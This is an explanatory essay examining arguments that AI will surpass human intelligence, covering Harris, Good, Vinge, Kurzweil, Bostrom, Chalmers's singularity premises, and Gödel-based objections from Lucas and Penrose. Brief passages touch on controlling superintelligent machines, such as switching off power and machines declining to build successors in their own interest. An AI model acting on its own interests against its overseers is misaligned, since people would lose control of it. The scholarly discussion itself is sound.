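# Will artificial intelligence inevitably surpass human intelligence, and what could stop it?

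## The argument that machines will overtake people

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that can do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as playing chess, translating a letter or planning a week's work. Machines already beat every human at some of these tasks. Since the early 1950s, some mathematicians, philosophers and inventors have argued that machines will eventually surpass people at nearly all of them. They reason that machines keep improving while human ability stays roughly the same, so machines must overtake people at some point unless the improvement stops.

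Much of the disagreement about whether machines will overtake people comes from loosely defined terms. *Intelligence* here means the ability to solve problems and reach goals across many kinds of task, judged by what a system does, regardless of whether it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) adopted the same rule in *The Singularity*, arguing that machines with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they had minds. *Human-level AI* is a machine that does at least as well as an average person across the range of intellectual tasks. *Superintelligence* is a machine that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual field. By Chalmers's suggested standard, it would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. These thresholds are far apart, and people who argue about when machines will "surpass human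 intelligence" often mean different ones.

### Two doors and three assumptions

The best-known popular version of the argument is *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, a 2016 TED talk by the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris. Harris asks his audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, computer hardware and software permanently stop improving. He thinks intelligence and automation are so valuable that only something that destroyed civilisation as we know it could cause this, such as a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact. Behind the second, people keep improving their machines until the machines are smarter than their makers and begin to improve themselves. The result may be an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine intelligence in which each generation of machines designs a better one.

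Anyone who doubts that the second door leads to superintelligence, Harris says, must find something wrong with one of three assumptions.

He starts from the claim that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Narrow machines already outperform people at particular jobs, and the brain, made of atoms like anything else, has general intelligence, meaning flexible thought across many domains. The brain is good evidence that matter can think, but weaker evidence that a computer can, or that people will work out how to build one that does. The argument needs both of those last two claims.

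He then assumes that people will keep improving their machines. They want cures for Alzheimer's disease and cancer, a better understanding of economic systems and better climate science, and they need intelligence to get them. He says "there's no brake to pull". This is a claim about human motives and institutions, and he discusses it in only a few sentences of the talk.

The last assumption, which Harris calls the crucial insight, is that humans do not stand at or near the peak of intelligence. If the human brain were at the peak, machines could match people but not surpass them. Harris describes a scale that rises from a chicken to ordinary people to John von Neumann, a twentieth-century mathematician whose colleagues were in awe of him, and says it seems overwhelmingly likely that the scale extends much further. He offers no measurement to support this. He argues mainly that nobody has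 a reason to think the scale ends with us, and adds that electronic circuits run about a million times faster than biochemical ones, so even a machine no cleverer than a good research team would outpace it.

### Why "any progress" might be enough

Harris says that the rate of progress does not matter and that people "just need to keep going". His argument does not depend on Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years) or any other exponential growth.

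If machine ability keeps rising steadily and human ability stays fixed, machines will eventually overtake people, however slow the rise. For example, if human ability stays at 100 and machine ability starts at 20 and rises by one point a year, machines reach the human level after 80 years. At half that rate they take 160 years, and at a tenth of a point a year they take 800. If machine ability instead doubles every two years, they take less than five.

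The graph's conclusion depends on machine intelligence climbing steadily and human intelligence staying flat. The climb must be steady because a curve whose yearly gains shrink toward zero can rise forever without passing 60. Harris never directly defends the assumption that human intelligence stays flat, but near the end of the talk he gives a reason that would support it. Building a superintelligent machine on its own is probably easier than building one and also completing the neuroscience needed to join it to human minds, and in a race the easier thing tends to happen first.

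Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, makes the other kind of argument, which rests almost entirely on the growth rate. He claims to have found a "law of accelerating returns", an exponential trend in technological progress. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he takes this trend to prove that "the Singularity" is inevitable. The word comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. Kurzweil uses it for the moment when progress becomes so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. He expects people to share in this progress by merging with their machines, so his argument is only partly about machines overtaking people.

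Kurzweil dates the singularity to about 2045, based on a calculation that AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs step by step. He expects a thousand dollars to buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second in the early 2030s. He expects the world to be spending a billion times that amount, about 10¹² dollars, on computing each year by then, so each year's new machines would add at least 10²⁶ computations per second. That is about his estimate of the combined capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, he expects a thousand dollars to buy 10²⁶ computations per second, which would give a year's production a billion times the capacity of the human race.

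This reasoning is much more fragile than the crossing lines. AI Impacts found no clear reason why the great disruption should come at a factor of a billion rather than at a factor of one, about a decade earlier. Kurzweil accepts that a thinking machine needs software as well as hardware. He expects the software to come from the study of the brain, which he believes is also improving exponentially, but he never shows that the software will arrive in time. His dates depend on every one of his growth rates holding.

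None of that refutes Harris's version of the argument. Its weakness is that it gives no date, so a decade of disappointing progress could never count against it.

### The forecasts and their dates

Little in the 2016 talk was new. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, presented on a BBC radio discussion programme, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1951) questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another of his remarks from that year, that if a machine can think, "it might think more intelligently than we do". Turing did not say when this might happen, but he added that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep such machines in their place by turning off the power at strategic moments.

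The statistician I. J. Good described the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). He imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Further progress would no longer depend on human effort. Good expected the first such machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's leading systems. He also thought it more probable than not that somebody would build it within the twentieth century, but nobody did.

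In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted that forecast and made his own. He told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because AI enthusiasts had already been saying "within thirty years" for thirty years, he gave a more specific range, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He also described what failure would look like. If a single neuron computes far more than most researchers believed, the computers of 1992 might have been a factor of ten billion short of a brain's computing power. In that case, he wrote, hardware progress would start to level off in the early 2000s and runaway growth in intelligence would never come.

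Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* then brought the idea to a wide readership. In it, he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a human in written conversation, and that the Singularity would come around 2045. His later book keeps the 2045 date, according to *The Prophet*, a review in The New Republic.

Other writers offered dates. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) set out a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. Chalmers records that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, wrote a 1996 essay predicting a singularity by 2021 and later marked it "obsolete".

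| Forecaster | What would arrive | Date given | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine far beyond any human | More likely than not by 2000 | Passed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Within thirty years (2023); 2030 at the outside | 2023 has passed, 2030 has not |
| Yudkowsky, 1996, as Chalmers reports | A singularity | 2021 | Passed |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | About 2033 | Still open |
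| Kurzweil, 2005, as AI Impacts reports | A machine that passes the Turing test; the Singularity | 2029; about 2045 | Both still open |

The missed forecasts are a reason to distrust how people picked the dates. Several forecasters extended a hardware trend and assumed that the rest would follow. Chalmers objected in 2010 that the bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The missed forecasts are much weaker evidence about whether machines will eventually overtake people. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) compares this to a journey in which nobody may be able to tell where the traveller will be after one hour, though it may be quite predictable that she will have arrived after five.

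### Can, will and inevitably will

People who make this argument, and people who attack it, tend to slide between three claims that need different kinds of support.

The claim that machines can surpass people is about what is possible. It is true if nothing in physics or in the nature of minds rules out such a machine, and if people can develop a workable design.

The claim that machines will surpass people is a forecast. It assumes that they could, and also that people will keep trying for long enough without anything getting in the way. Chalmers uses the word *defeater* for anything that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have to build more intelligent ones. His examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Chalmers seems to have been more confident about the possibility than the forecast. He argued that the standard objections to machine intelligence fail,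 but put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half".

The claim that machines will inevitably surpass people is much stronger than the claim that they probably will. It means that every realistic course of events leads to that outcome. Even a forecast held with 95 per cent confidence does not go that far, because it leaves a 5 per cent chance that machines will not surpass people.

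Harris's argument does not show that machines will inevitably overtake people. It includes the condition "unless we are interrupted", and his first door describes how machines might never overtake us. The argument shows that they will if progress continues, so its conclusion is only as certain as the assumption that people will keep making progress. Even so, Harris says later in the talk that people will "inevitably" build superintelligent AI. *Sam Harris TED Talk* (Davey, 2016), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with the risks of AI, makes the claim more strongly. It presents the three assumptions as all one needs to recognise "the inevitability of superintelligent AI".

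Vinge argues for the strong claim that machines will inevitably overtake people. "If the technological Singularity can happen, it will", he writes, even if every government understands the threat and is in deadly fear of it. He reasons that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that outlaws it merely ensures that someone else gets there first. The argument holds only if no ban could ever bind all the rivals at once. Whether one could depends on how governments behave, which has to be learned from history rather than from facts about computers.

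Bostrom links what is possible to what will be developed more carefully, through what he calls the *technological completion conjecture*. He proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This is about as strong a version as a careful writer has made, and it still depends on those efforts continuing. He reasons that a capability researchers neglect today gets easier to obtain as instruments and general understanding improve, until even a tiny effort is enough. The conjecture does not require history to follow a fixed course, and Bostrom allows that in a rerun of history the Industrial Revolution might have come at another time and place, or not at all. He also explains how the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible and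 yet too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might simply never develop it although research in general went on. He adds that obtaining a capability does not mean that anyone will use it.

### Where the argument could fail

The argument has at least eight weak points, and different kinds of evidence bear on them. Surveys of experts are relevant to all eight, but only indirectly, because they record what informed people think of the other evidence.

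- There may be no single quantity called intelligence on which to rank people and machines, in which case there are no lines to cross, and only conceptual argument can settle that.
- The human mind may do something that no rule-following machine can do, as the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have claimed, and here the evidence is mathematical proof, in particular Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal systems.
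- Thought may depend on something that is not physical at all, a possibility that laboratory work on brains can make more or less believable.
- Physics may cap what a computing machine can do at or below the level of a brain, and calculations of energy, heat and speed show how much room there is.
- Progress may level off before it reaches the human line, which is a matter for tests of AI systems and for measured trends.
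- People may raise their own ability just as quickly, through biology or by joining themselves to machines, and to judge that one has to compare the two rates of improvement.
- A disaster may end research for good, and the best guide to how likely that is comes from historical cases of societies that collapsed and of what survived them.
- People may decide to stop and make the decision stick, as they have tried to do with other technologies, and the history of those attempts is the evidence.

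## Whether the argument is sound as reasoning

Harris's claim that "any progress is enough" to take machines past people is false if taken literally, because progress can continue forever without reaching the human level. His argument needs a stronger assumption than the one he states.

### Progress that never arrives

Suppose machines score 50 on some scale of ability and people score 100. Machines gain 20 points in the first year, 10 in the second, 5 in the third, and so on, with the gain halving each year. They keep improving forever, but their total gain never exceeds 40 points, so their score never passes 90.

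| Points gained each year | What happens to machines that start at 50 |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 ... | They reach 100 after 50 years |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 ... | They reach 100 after about 3 × 10²¹ years |
| 20, 10, 5, 2.5 ... | They creep towards 90 and never pass it |
| 30, 15, 7.5, 3.75 ... | They pass 100 in the third year and creep towards 110 |

Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total has no upper limit, so the machines would eventually reach human level. That would take about 200 billion times the present age of the universe, so Harris would be right in theory but not in practice. The last row shows that a ceiling on machine intelligence doesn't undermine his argument if the ceiling is above human level.

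Early results are a poor guide to which row describes the real world. After one year, the machines that will stall below 90 have reached 70, while those that gain a steady point a year have reached 51 and need about 40 years to catch up.

So the argument works only if progress does not level off below human intelligence, and reaches that level before something else ends the effort. Harris's claim that humans are nowhere near the peak of intelligence implies that greater intelligence is possible, but not that anyone's methods will lead to it.

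Harris also says that progress need not be exponential, but even steady progress may require exponential growth in the resources that go into AI. The technology writer Kevin Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that machine intelligence was growing exponentially. Kurzweil answered that each new level of ability takes an exponential improvement in computation and algorithms, so the levels come at a steady pace. If he is right, ability would rise roughly as it does in the 1, 1/2, 1/3 row if inputs grew only by a fixed amount each year.

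### Chalmers's version, premise by premise

Chalmers gave a more careful argument with three premises. The *equivalence premise* is that there will be human-level AI within centuries. The *extension premise* is that, within decades of human-level AI, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The *amplification premise* is that superintelligence will follow within decades of that. Each premise is meant to hold only "absent defeaters". It follows from these premises that, if no defeater intervenes, there will be superintelligence within centuries or a little longer, so anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

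Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it keeps people from using a capacity they have. If people lack the ability to build such machines, however hard they try, no defeater is involved and the conclusion is false. This restriction keeps the argument from being empty. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would only be that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. He admits that the distinction is sometimes blurry, since a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of ability.

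He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. The *emulation argument* starts from the claim that the brain is a machine, meaning a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. He adds that people will eventually be able to emulate it, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour. An emulation that behaved like a person would be human-level AI. Engineers could build it by copying the brain, without a theory of intelligence.

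Some critics appeal to Gödel's theorem or to a non-physical mind to deny that a machine could copy what the brain does. Those objections depend on mathematics and neuroscience. Others think the brain is too complicated to copy. Replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers allowed until the end of this century for good simulations of individual cells and their connections, a second century for the remaining details of neurons' internal structure and the brain's layout, and a third for the body and its surroundings. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates".

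Kelly has a more practical objection. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other only if one ignores limits on time and memory, so an emulation could be possible in principle but useless in practice. He suspects that humanlike thought at a useful speed needs something close to human tissue, in which case it would be cheaper to make a human. Chalmers disagrees, but neither has shown that he is right, and they can't settle this engineering question by appealing to the definition of a computer.

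The *evolutionary argument* is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should manage it much faster. Carl Shulman and Bostrom objected in their commentary that evolution may have been very lucky. Intelligent beings can only find themselves where evolution succeeded, so we would observe our own existence whether intelligence evolves easily or almost never. Octopuses are slight evidence that intelligence is not so hard to evolve, because theirs evolved separately from ours and we did not need it in order to exist. Chalmers concluded that the evolutionary argument should probably be secondary to the argument from emulation.

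The extension premise depends on how the first human-level AI is created. Chalmers argues that people will create it by an *extendible method*, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. He points out that biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because better sex would not produce more intelligent babies. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because past a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. His main argument for the equivalence premise relies on emulation, so it gives no direct support to the extension premise. He replies that emulated brains, running on fast hardware or in large groups, would help people find an extendible method.

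Machine learning looks much better in this respect, since people can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, and if human-level AI does too, the worry about emulation hardly matters.

### The proportionality thesis

The amplification premise comes from Good's idea of machines that design ever better machines, which Chalmers turns into a proof by repetition. If the first machine more intelligent than its designers exceeds them by some amount δ (delta), and every machine builds a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough generations will reach superintelligence. He suggests treating δ as a ratio. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, 49 generations are enough, so the pattern does not have to continue forever.

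It does have to continue for that long, though, and for this the argument relies on the *proportionality thesis*, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the most crucial assumption in this part of the argument, and describes how it could fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplied together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on), these gains level off at about 21 per cent above the start.

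This is the same kind of convergence that kept the machines below 90, but here the machines start at or above the human level. If the proportionality thesis is false, there may be no intelligence explosion and no superintelligence, but machines could still surpass people and then level off slightly above them.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of ever smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already require every increase to be at least δ. He is right about the logic, but real increases might not be that large.

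Chalmers has little evidence for his proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example is that Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. One example, chosen because it turned out so well, is weak support for a general law. A teacher in the audience at Berkeley offered him a parody of the argument. If people could train a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people would expect that to happen. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the brain may cap what teaching can achieve, and that a defender of the original argument can say AI design is different. Perhaps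 it is, but the parody shows that an argument of this form depends on whether its proportionality thesis is true.

Chalmers accepted that his argument may depend largely on this thesis, and was mildly disappointed that no commentator had concentrated on it. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a later critique of the idea that AI will grow through repeated self-improvement, does challenge the thesis, partly with figures on falling returns to research.

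The amplification argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for almost any scale on which it works, there will be another, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it fails. He therefore limits the argument to scales that fit our ordinary sense of what counts as more intelligent. The simpler claim that machines will surpass people does not have this problem, because switching to a logarithmic scale changes the distances between scores but not which score is higher.

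### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers groups the possible obstacles to an intelligence explosion into three classes. *Structural obstacles* prevent ability from building on itself. Intelligence may have a ceiling near the human level, people may be unable to build anything smarter than themselves, or the gains may shrink with each generation. *Correlation obstacles* arise if the ability that grows doesn't matter much. For example, machines might keep getting better at programming without getting better at science or at making peace.

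*Manifestation obstacles*, or defeaters, keep an existing capacity from being used. Some are situational, such as an energy shortage or a war that ends technological progress. Chalmers notes that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, though he expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines. Other defeaters are motivational, and he thinks these are the most likely. People may no longer want to build such machines, or may use legal, financial or military means to stop others from building them. The machines might not build successors, either because people designed them not to or because successors would not be in their interests.

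One reply is that a single advanced machine with a strong drive to create better ones would make the outcome inevitable. Chalmers thinks this may be correct if that machine comes first, but if it comes later, other advanced machines might control it. He does not think defeaters are certain or even obvious, but his argument allows for them, and so for a future in which machines never surpass humans.

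The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) objected that the argument proves both too much and too little. It proves too much, he says, because by the same reasoning superintelligence would already exist. Borrowing from Bostrom, he argues that if superintelligent beings are likely, simulated people probably far outnumber unsimulated ones, so we are probably simulated too. Prinz adds that our creators would probably destroy us before we built anything that threatened them. Chalmers replied that such beings would probably run most of their simulations unobserved, millions at a time, to gather statistics, and that with precautions against leaks they would have little to fear from us.

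Prinz also objects that the argument proves too little, because disease, environmental destruction or weapons may end human life first. Chalmers did not dispute this, and said he was happy with the limited conclusion that superintelligence will come if there are no defeaters. Both disasters Prinz describes are defeaters, so neither gives a reason to reject a premise. They do count against predicting superintelligence without that condition.

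### What research would eventually find

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture provides another argument for the conclusion, one that does not require machines to improve themselves. The conjecture implies that people will eventually develop superhuman AI if it is possible and research never effectively ceases.

Bostrom allows that a technology may be possible and yet too hard for people ever to develop. This is the same problem as the ceiling at 90, and the conjecture assumes that no important capability lies above such a ceiling. People might also never develop a technology that is within their reach, as would happen if they permanently banned advanced AI but went on studying medicine and physics. A collapse of civilisation that ended research would not make the conjecture false, because it only applies while research continues.

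He also gives a weaker version, in which people eventually obtain *most* of the important capabilities. That is easier to believe but much less useful here, since superhuman AI could be one of the exceptions.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Talk of levels and ceilings assumes that minds can be ranked, which Kelly denies. In a 2017 essay he argued that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If there were a single scale, he says, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot and a blue whale, but they have no evidence of such a ranking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it is much less capable in other respects. A calculator is extremely good at arithmetic but can't do anything else.

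This is a good objection to drawing intelligence as one line on a graph, but it does not show that machines cannot surpass people. A machine that did better than people at every kind of thinking they do would surpass them, however anyone weighed one kind against another. To rule that out, Kelly also claims that engineering always involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He compares AI to the industrial revolution, which after two hundred years has produced machines that beat people at running speed, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine that beats an average person at everything physical.

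The comparison concedes a good deal, because if AI systems followed the same pattern, some machine would beat people in every intellectual speciality, even if no single machine beat them in all of them. The trade-off is also too weak to support Kelly's argument. A general system may lose to a specialised machine at chess and still beat every human at it, and a large system can contain specialised systems or call on them.

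Chalmers anticipated the objection and restated his argument without the word "intelligence", using two separate capacities, G and H. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability. People can create systems with more of it than they have, and each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with still more. H is something people care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, and large enough increases in G always bring some increase in H. If these conditions hold and there are no defeaters, G will explode and H will rise with it.

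The restatement works, but it still relies on the proportionality thesis, now as a claim about G, and it leaves open whether each H that people care about rises with G. Chalmers thinks this is more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy. He adds that systems with a great deal of G might be able to build systems with more H even if they lacked H themselves. Kelly's objection therefore does not defeat the argument, but it splits one sweeping conclusion into many narrower ones, some of which could be true while others are false.

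Kelly also argues that no physical quantity is infinite, so intelligence is presumably finite too, and he asks what evidence there is that the limit "is not us". But a limit matters here only if it is close to the human level, and the fact that temperature and space are finite is no reason to think it is. Chalmers thinks it would be extremely surprising if evolution, an unguided process, had come close to the best possible intelligence. His reasoning is stronger than Kelly's, although he admits that he has no knockdown argument that superintelligence is possible.

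### Whether machines could exceed us only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that people can build thinking machines but denies that the machines could be of a higher kind than people. He holds that people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can understand. Just as one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory, a person could follow any explanation that a machine could. On this view, machines could exceed people only in speed and memory.

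If Deutsch is right, no machine could be as far beyond us as we are beyond mice, which cannot understand a proof at any speed. Whether that stops machines from surpassing people depends on how intelligence is defined. Chalmers stipulates that extra speed alone does not count as extra intelligence, so by his definition Deutsch's claim would rule out superintelligence. If intelligence is judged by results, speed and memory do count, because a machine that finds a cure in an afternoon has outperformed a person who needs fifty years.

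By Harris's figure, a machine could think a million times faster than we do. Even if it were no cleverer than a university research team, it would do 20,000 years of intellectual work in a week, and five years of thinking would take it less than three minutes. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses over five years. He places this being as far beyond us as we are beyond a dog, or perhaps even a mouse.

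These figures overstate what speed can do, because thinking is only part of most research. Kelly points out that cells take days or years to respond to an experiment, however fast the experimenter thinks, and that physicists a thousand times cleverer than today's would still need a particle collider. A week of very fast thought therefore matches 20,000 years of human work only on problems that thought alone can solve, such as those in mathematics. On other problems, the machine would have to wait for experimental results, as people do, though it would still have a large advantage in choosing which experiments to run.

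So Deutsch concedes most of what the overtaking argument needs. He also allows that people could keep up by using computers to add to their own speed and memory. That would help only if a person could direct the faster machine without slowing it to a human pace.

### What reasoning alone can settle

Chalmers set out his argument in premises so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say where the argument goes wrong. By his count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical. Three of those engaged with his arguments in detail, but the other four didn't really do so. He called the exercise partially successful. Sceptics can see from the premises what they could deny, but whether a machine can do what a brain does and whether AI will keep improving are questions of fact that we can't settle by examining the argument's form.

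## Mathematical arguments that no machine can match a human mind

Several philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have claimed that it can be proved mathematically that no machine could do everything a brain does. If they are right, Chalmers's equivalence premise is false, and machines will stay below the human level no matter how long people improve them.

These arguments start from Gödel's theorem about the limits of proof, the unpredictability of complex systems, and the time it takes to learn from data. Someone who thinks the mind is wholly physical could accept any of them. A brain could be made only of atoms and still do something that no computer program can do, or that nobody could ever work out how to program.

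If an argument would also rule out human intelligence, it contains an error, because intelligent humans exist. It also matters whether the argument limits how well a machine can perform, or only how certain anyone can be that its answers are right.

### What Gödel proved

A *formal system* is a list of starting assumptions (axioms) and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them. A machine can check a proof in such a system by following the rules, without interpreting the symbols. The system is *consistent* if nobody can derive both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent system is useless, because in ordinary logic every statement follows from a contradiction.

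In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth. For each such system, he showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "this statement cannot be proved in this system". If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, because checking a proof is a form of arithmetic. That would contradict G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G means, G is true.

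He also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This matters because the reasoning above shows only that G is true *if* the system is consistent. A machine can follow that reasoning as well as we can and prove the same conditional statement. But it can't prove that it is consistent, so it can't conclude that G is true.

### Lucas against the machine

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used Gödel's theorem to argue that the mind is not a machine. Any machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions. In principle, we could write them all down as a formal system whose theorems are the arithmetical truths that the machine can produce. That system has a Gödel statement, which the machine cannot produce as true but which we can see is true. Lucas concluded that the machine is not a complete model of the mind.

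Adding the missing statement to the machine's axioms doesn't solve the problem, because it makes a different machine with a new Gödel statement of its own. Giving the machine a rule for adding such statements forever doesn't help either, because the rule becomes part of the machine and yields yet another statement that it can't prove. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent must first name a particular machine, and he then finds its Gödel statement.

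Turing (1950) had already answered an argument of this kind. He accepted that every machine has such limits, but pointed out that people had only asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has none. He added that people give wrong answers too often themselves to take much pleasure in a machine's failure. A person who beats one machine also hasn't beaten them all, since another machine may be able to answer the question that the first could not.

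Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. He conceded that the question the machine fails on is "rather niggling, even trivial", and that machines might one day outdo human minds in nearly every respect.

Lucas's argument does not bear on whether machines will overtake people. A machine that beat everyone at science, strategy and persuasion but could not prove its own Gödel statement would still have surpassed us by any sensible standard. Lucas also allowed that someone might build a system so complex that it had a mind of its own and got the Gödel question right. He would no longer call it a machine, but that would not change whether it had outperformed people.

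### Whether people can vouch for their own reasoning

Even as an argument about sameness, this one is weak where it claims that we can *see* that the Gödel statement is true. We can see that only if we know that the system is consistent. If the machine is supposed to be a copy of Lucas's own mind, he has to know that his own reasoning is consistent. Lucas credits this objection to the logician Hartley Rogers, and a related one, that people may be inconsistent machines, to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If people are consistent machines, they can't prove that they are consistent. Like the machine, they can prove only that the Gödel statement is true if the system is consistent.

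Lucas had several answers to the objection that human minds may be inconsistent. People do contradict themselves, but by mistake rather than as a policy, and they withdraw one of the two claims when they notice. A truly inconsistent machine would assert anything, which sane people don't do. Lucas also argued that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all.

None of this shows that we are consistent. Having to assume something does not make it true, and an inconsistency may stay hidden for a long time. Lucas himself mentions naive set theory, the common-sense theory of collections, which turned out to contain a contradiction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* gives a more ordinary example, from Drew McDermott. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map, and eleven years passed before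 another mathematician showed that it was wrong.

In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf found another gap in the argument. To write down a machine's Gödel statement, one has to understand its program, and a program equal to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help him. But if he needs a computer to find the statement, it is no longer clear that his mind has beaten the machine.

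People also seem to have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so the sentence is true, and everyone else can say so consistently. Nobody would conclude that Lucas was less intelligent than his readers. A similar sentence can be written about anyone, so failing on one doesn't show that a mind is inferior.

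### Penrose's two arguments

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate, and he looked for it in quantum physics. The 1989 version resembled Lucas's but used Turing's related theorem about computations that never halt. The 1994 book contains two further arguments, which Chalmers (1995) criticized step by step in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*.

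Penrose first argues that no system we could *know* to be sound, meaning that it proves only truths, can capture all our mathematical reasoning. Chalmers agrees, because Gödel's theorem would lead us to expect this if we were a sound system ourselves. Penrose therefore has to rule out that we are a sound system whose soundness we can't recognise. He argues that we could check the system's axioms and rules one at a time and see that each was valid.

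Chalmers replies that the system might be a simulation of an entire brain, which takes in a statement and answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the brain itself, and nobody could tell by inspecting them whether they were valid. He mentions artificial neural networks as programs that do not break down into axioms and rules of inference. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so his reply is stronger now than it was in 1995.

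Penrose's other argument is more ingenious, and most commentators missed it. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that I am F, meaning that the formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, so F must be sound. So must F′, which is F with the extra assumption "I am F".
3. The Gödel statement of F′ must therefore be true, and I can see that it is.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that statement.
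5. But I am reasoning as F with the assumption that I am F, so my powers are exactly those of F′.
6. F′ therefore both can and cannot reach the statement. This is impossible, so I am not F, whatever F may be.

Chalmers found no quick refutation, and decided that the flaw is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, he showed that this claim leads to a contradiction by itself. An example uses the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". Anyone who believed it would be wrong, so a sound reasoner doesn't believe it, which makes it true. A reasoner who is certain that she is sound can follow this reasoning and conclude that the sentence is true, but her believing it makes it false.

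That contradiction does not depend on the reasoner being a computer. Penrose blames his own contradiction on the assumption that he is a computable system, but he could equally blame the assumption that he knows he is sound.

Penrose (1996) answered that the paradox comes from letting the reasoner make claims about anything. His argument needs only claims that a particular computation will never halt, and "I do not believe this sentence" is not such a claim. A reasoner who makes only claims about computations can therefore trust herself without contradiction. Penrose imagines, for example, a reasoner who asserts that a computation will never halt exactly when that is true. No computer could do this, but the idea is coherent.

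The reply shows that mathematicians can trust their own methods without paradox, but not that they are justified in doing so. A computer could search its own claims for a mistake and halt if it found one. "All my claims of this kind are true" would then mean that the search never halts, which Gödel's theorem prevents a sound computer from proving. Penrose therefore needs mathematicians to know with complete certainty that their methods will never produce a false claim of this kind. If they are only very confident, a computer could be very confident in its own methods too. Penrose distinguishes correctable slips from truths that mathematicians find "unassailable", but McDermott thought this notion far too vague to support the argument.

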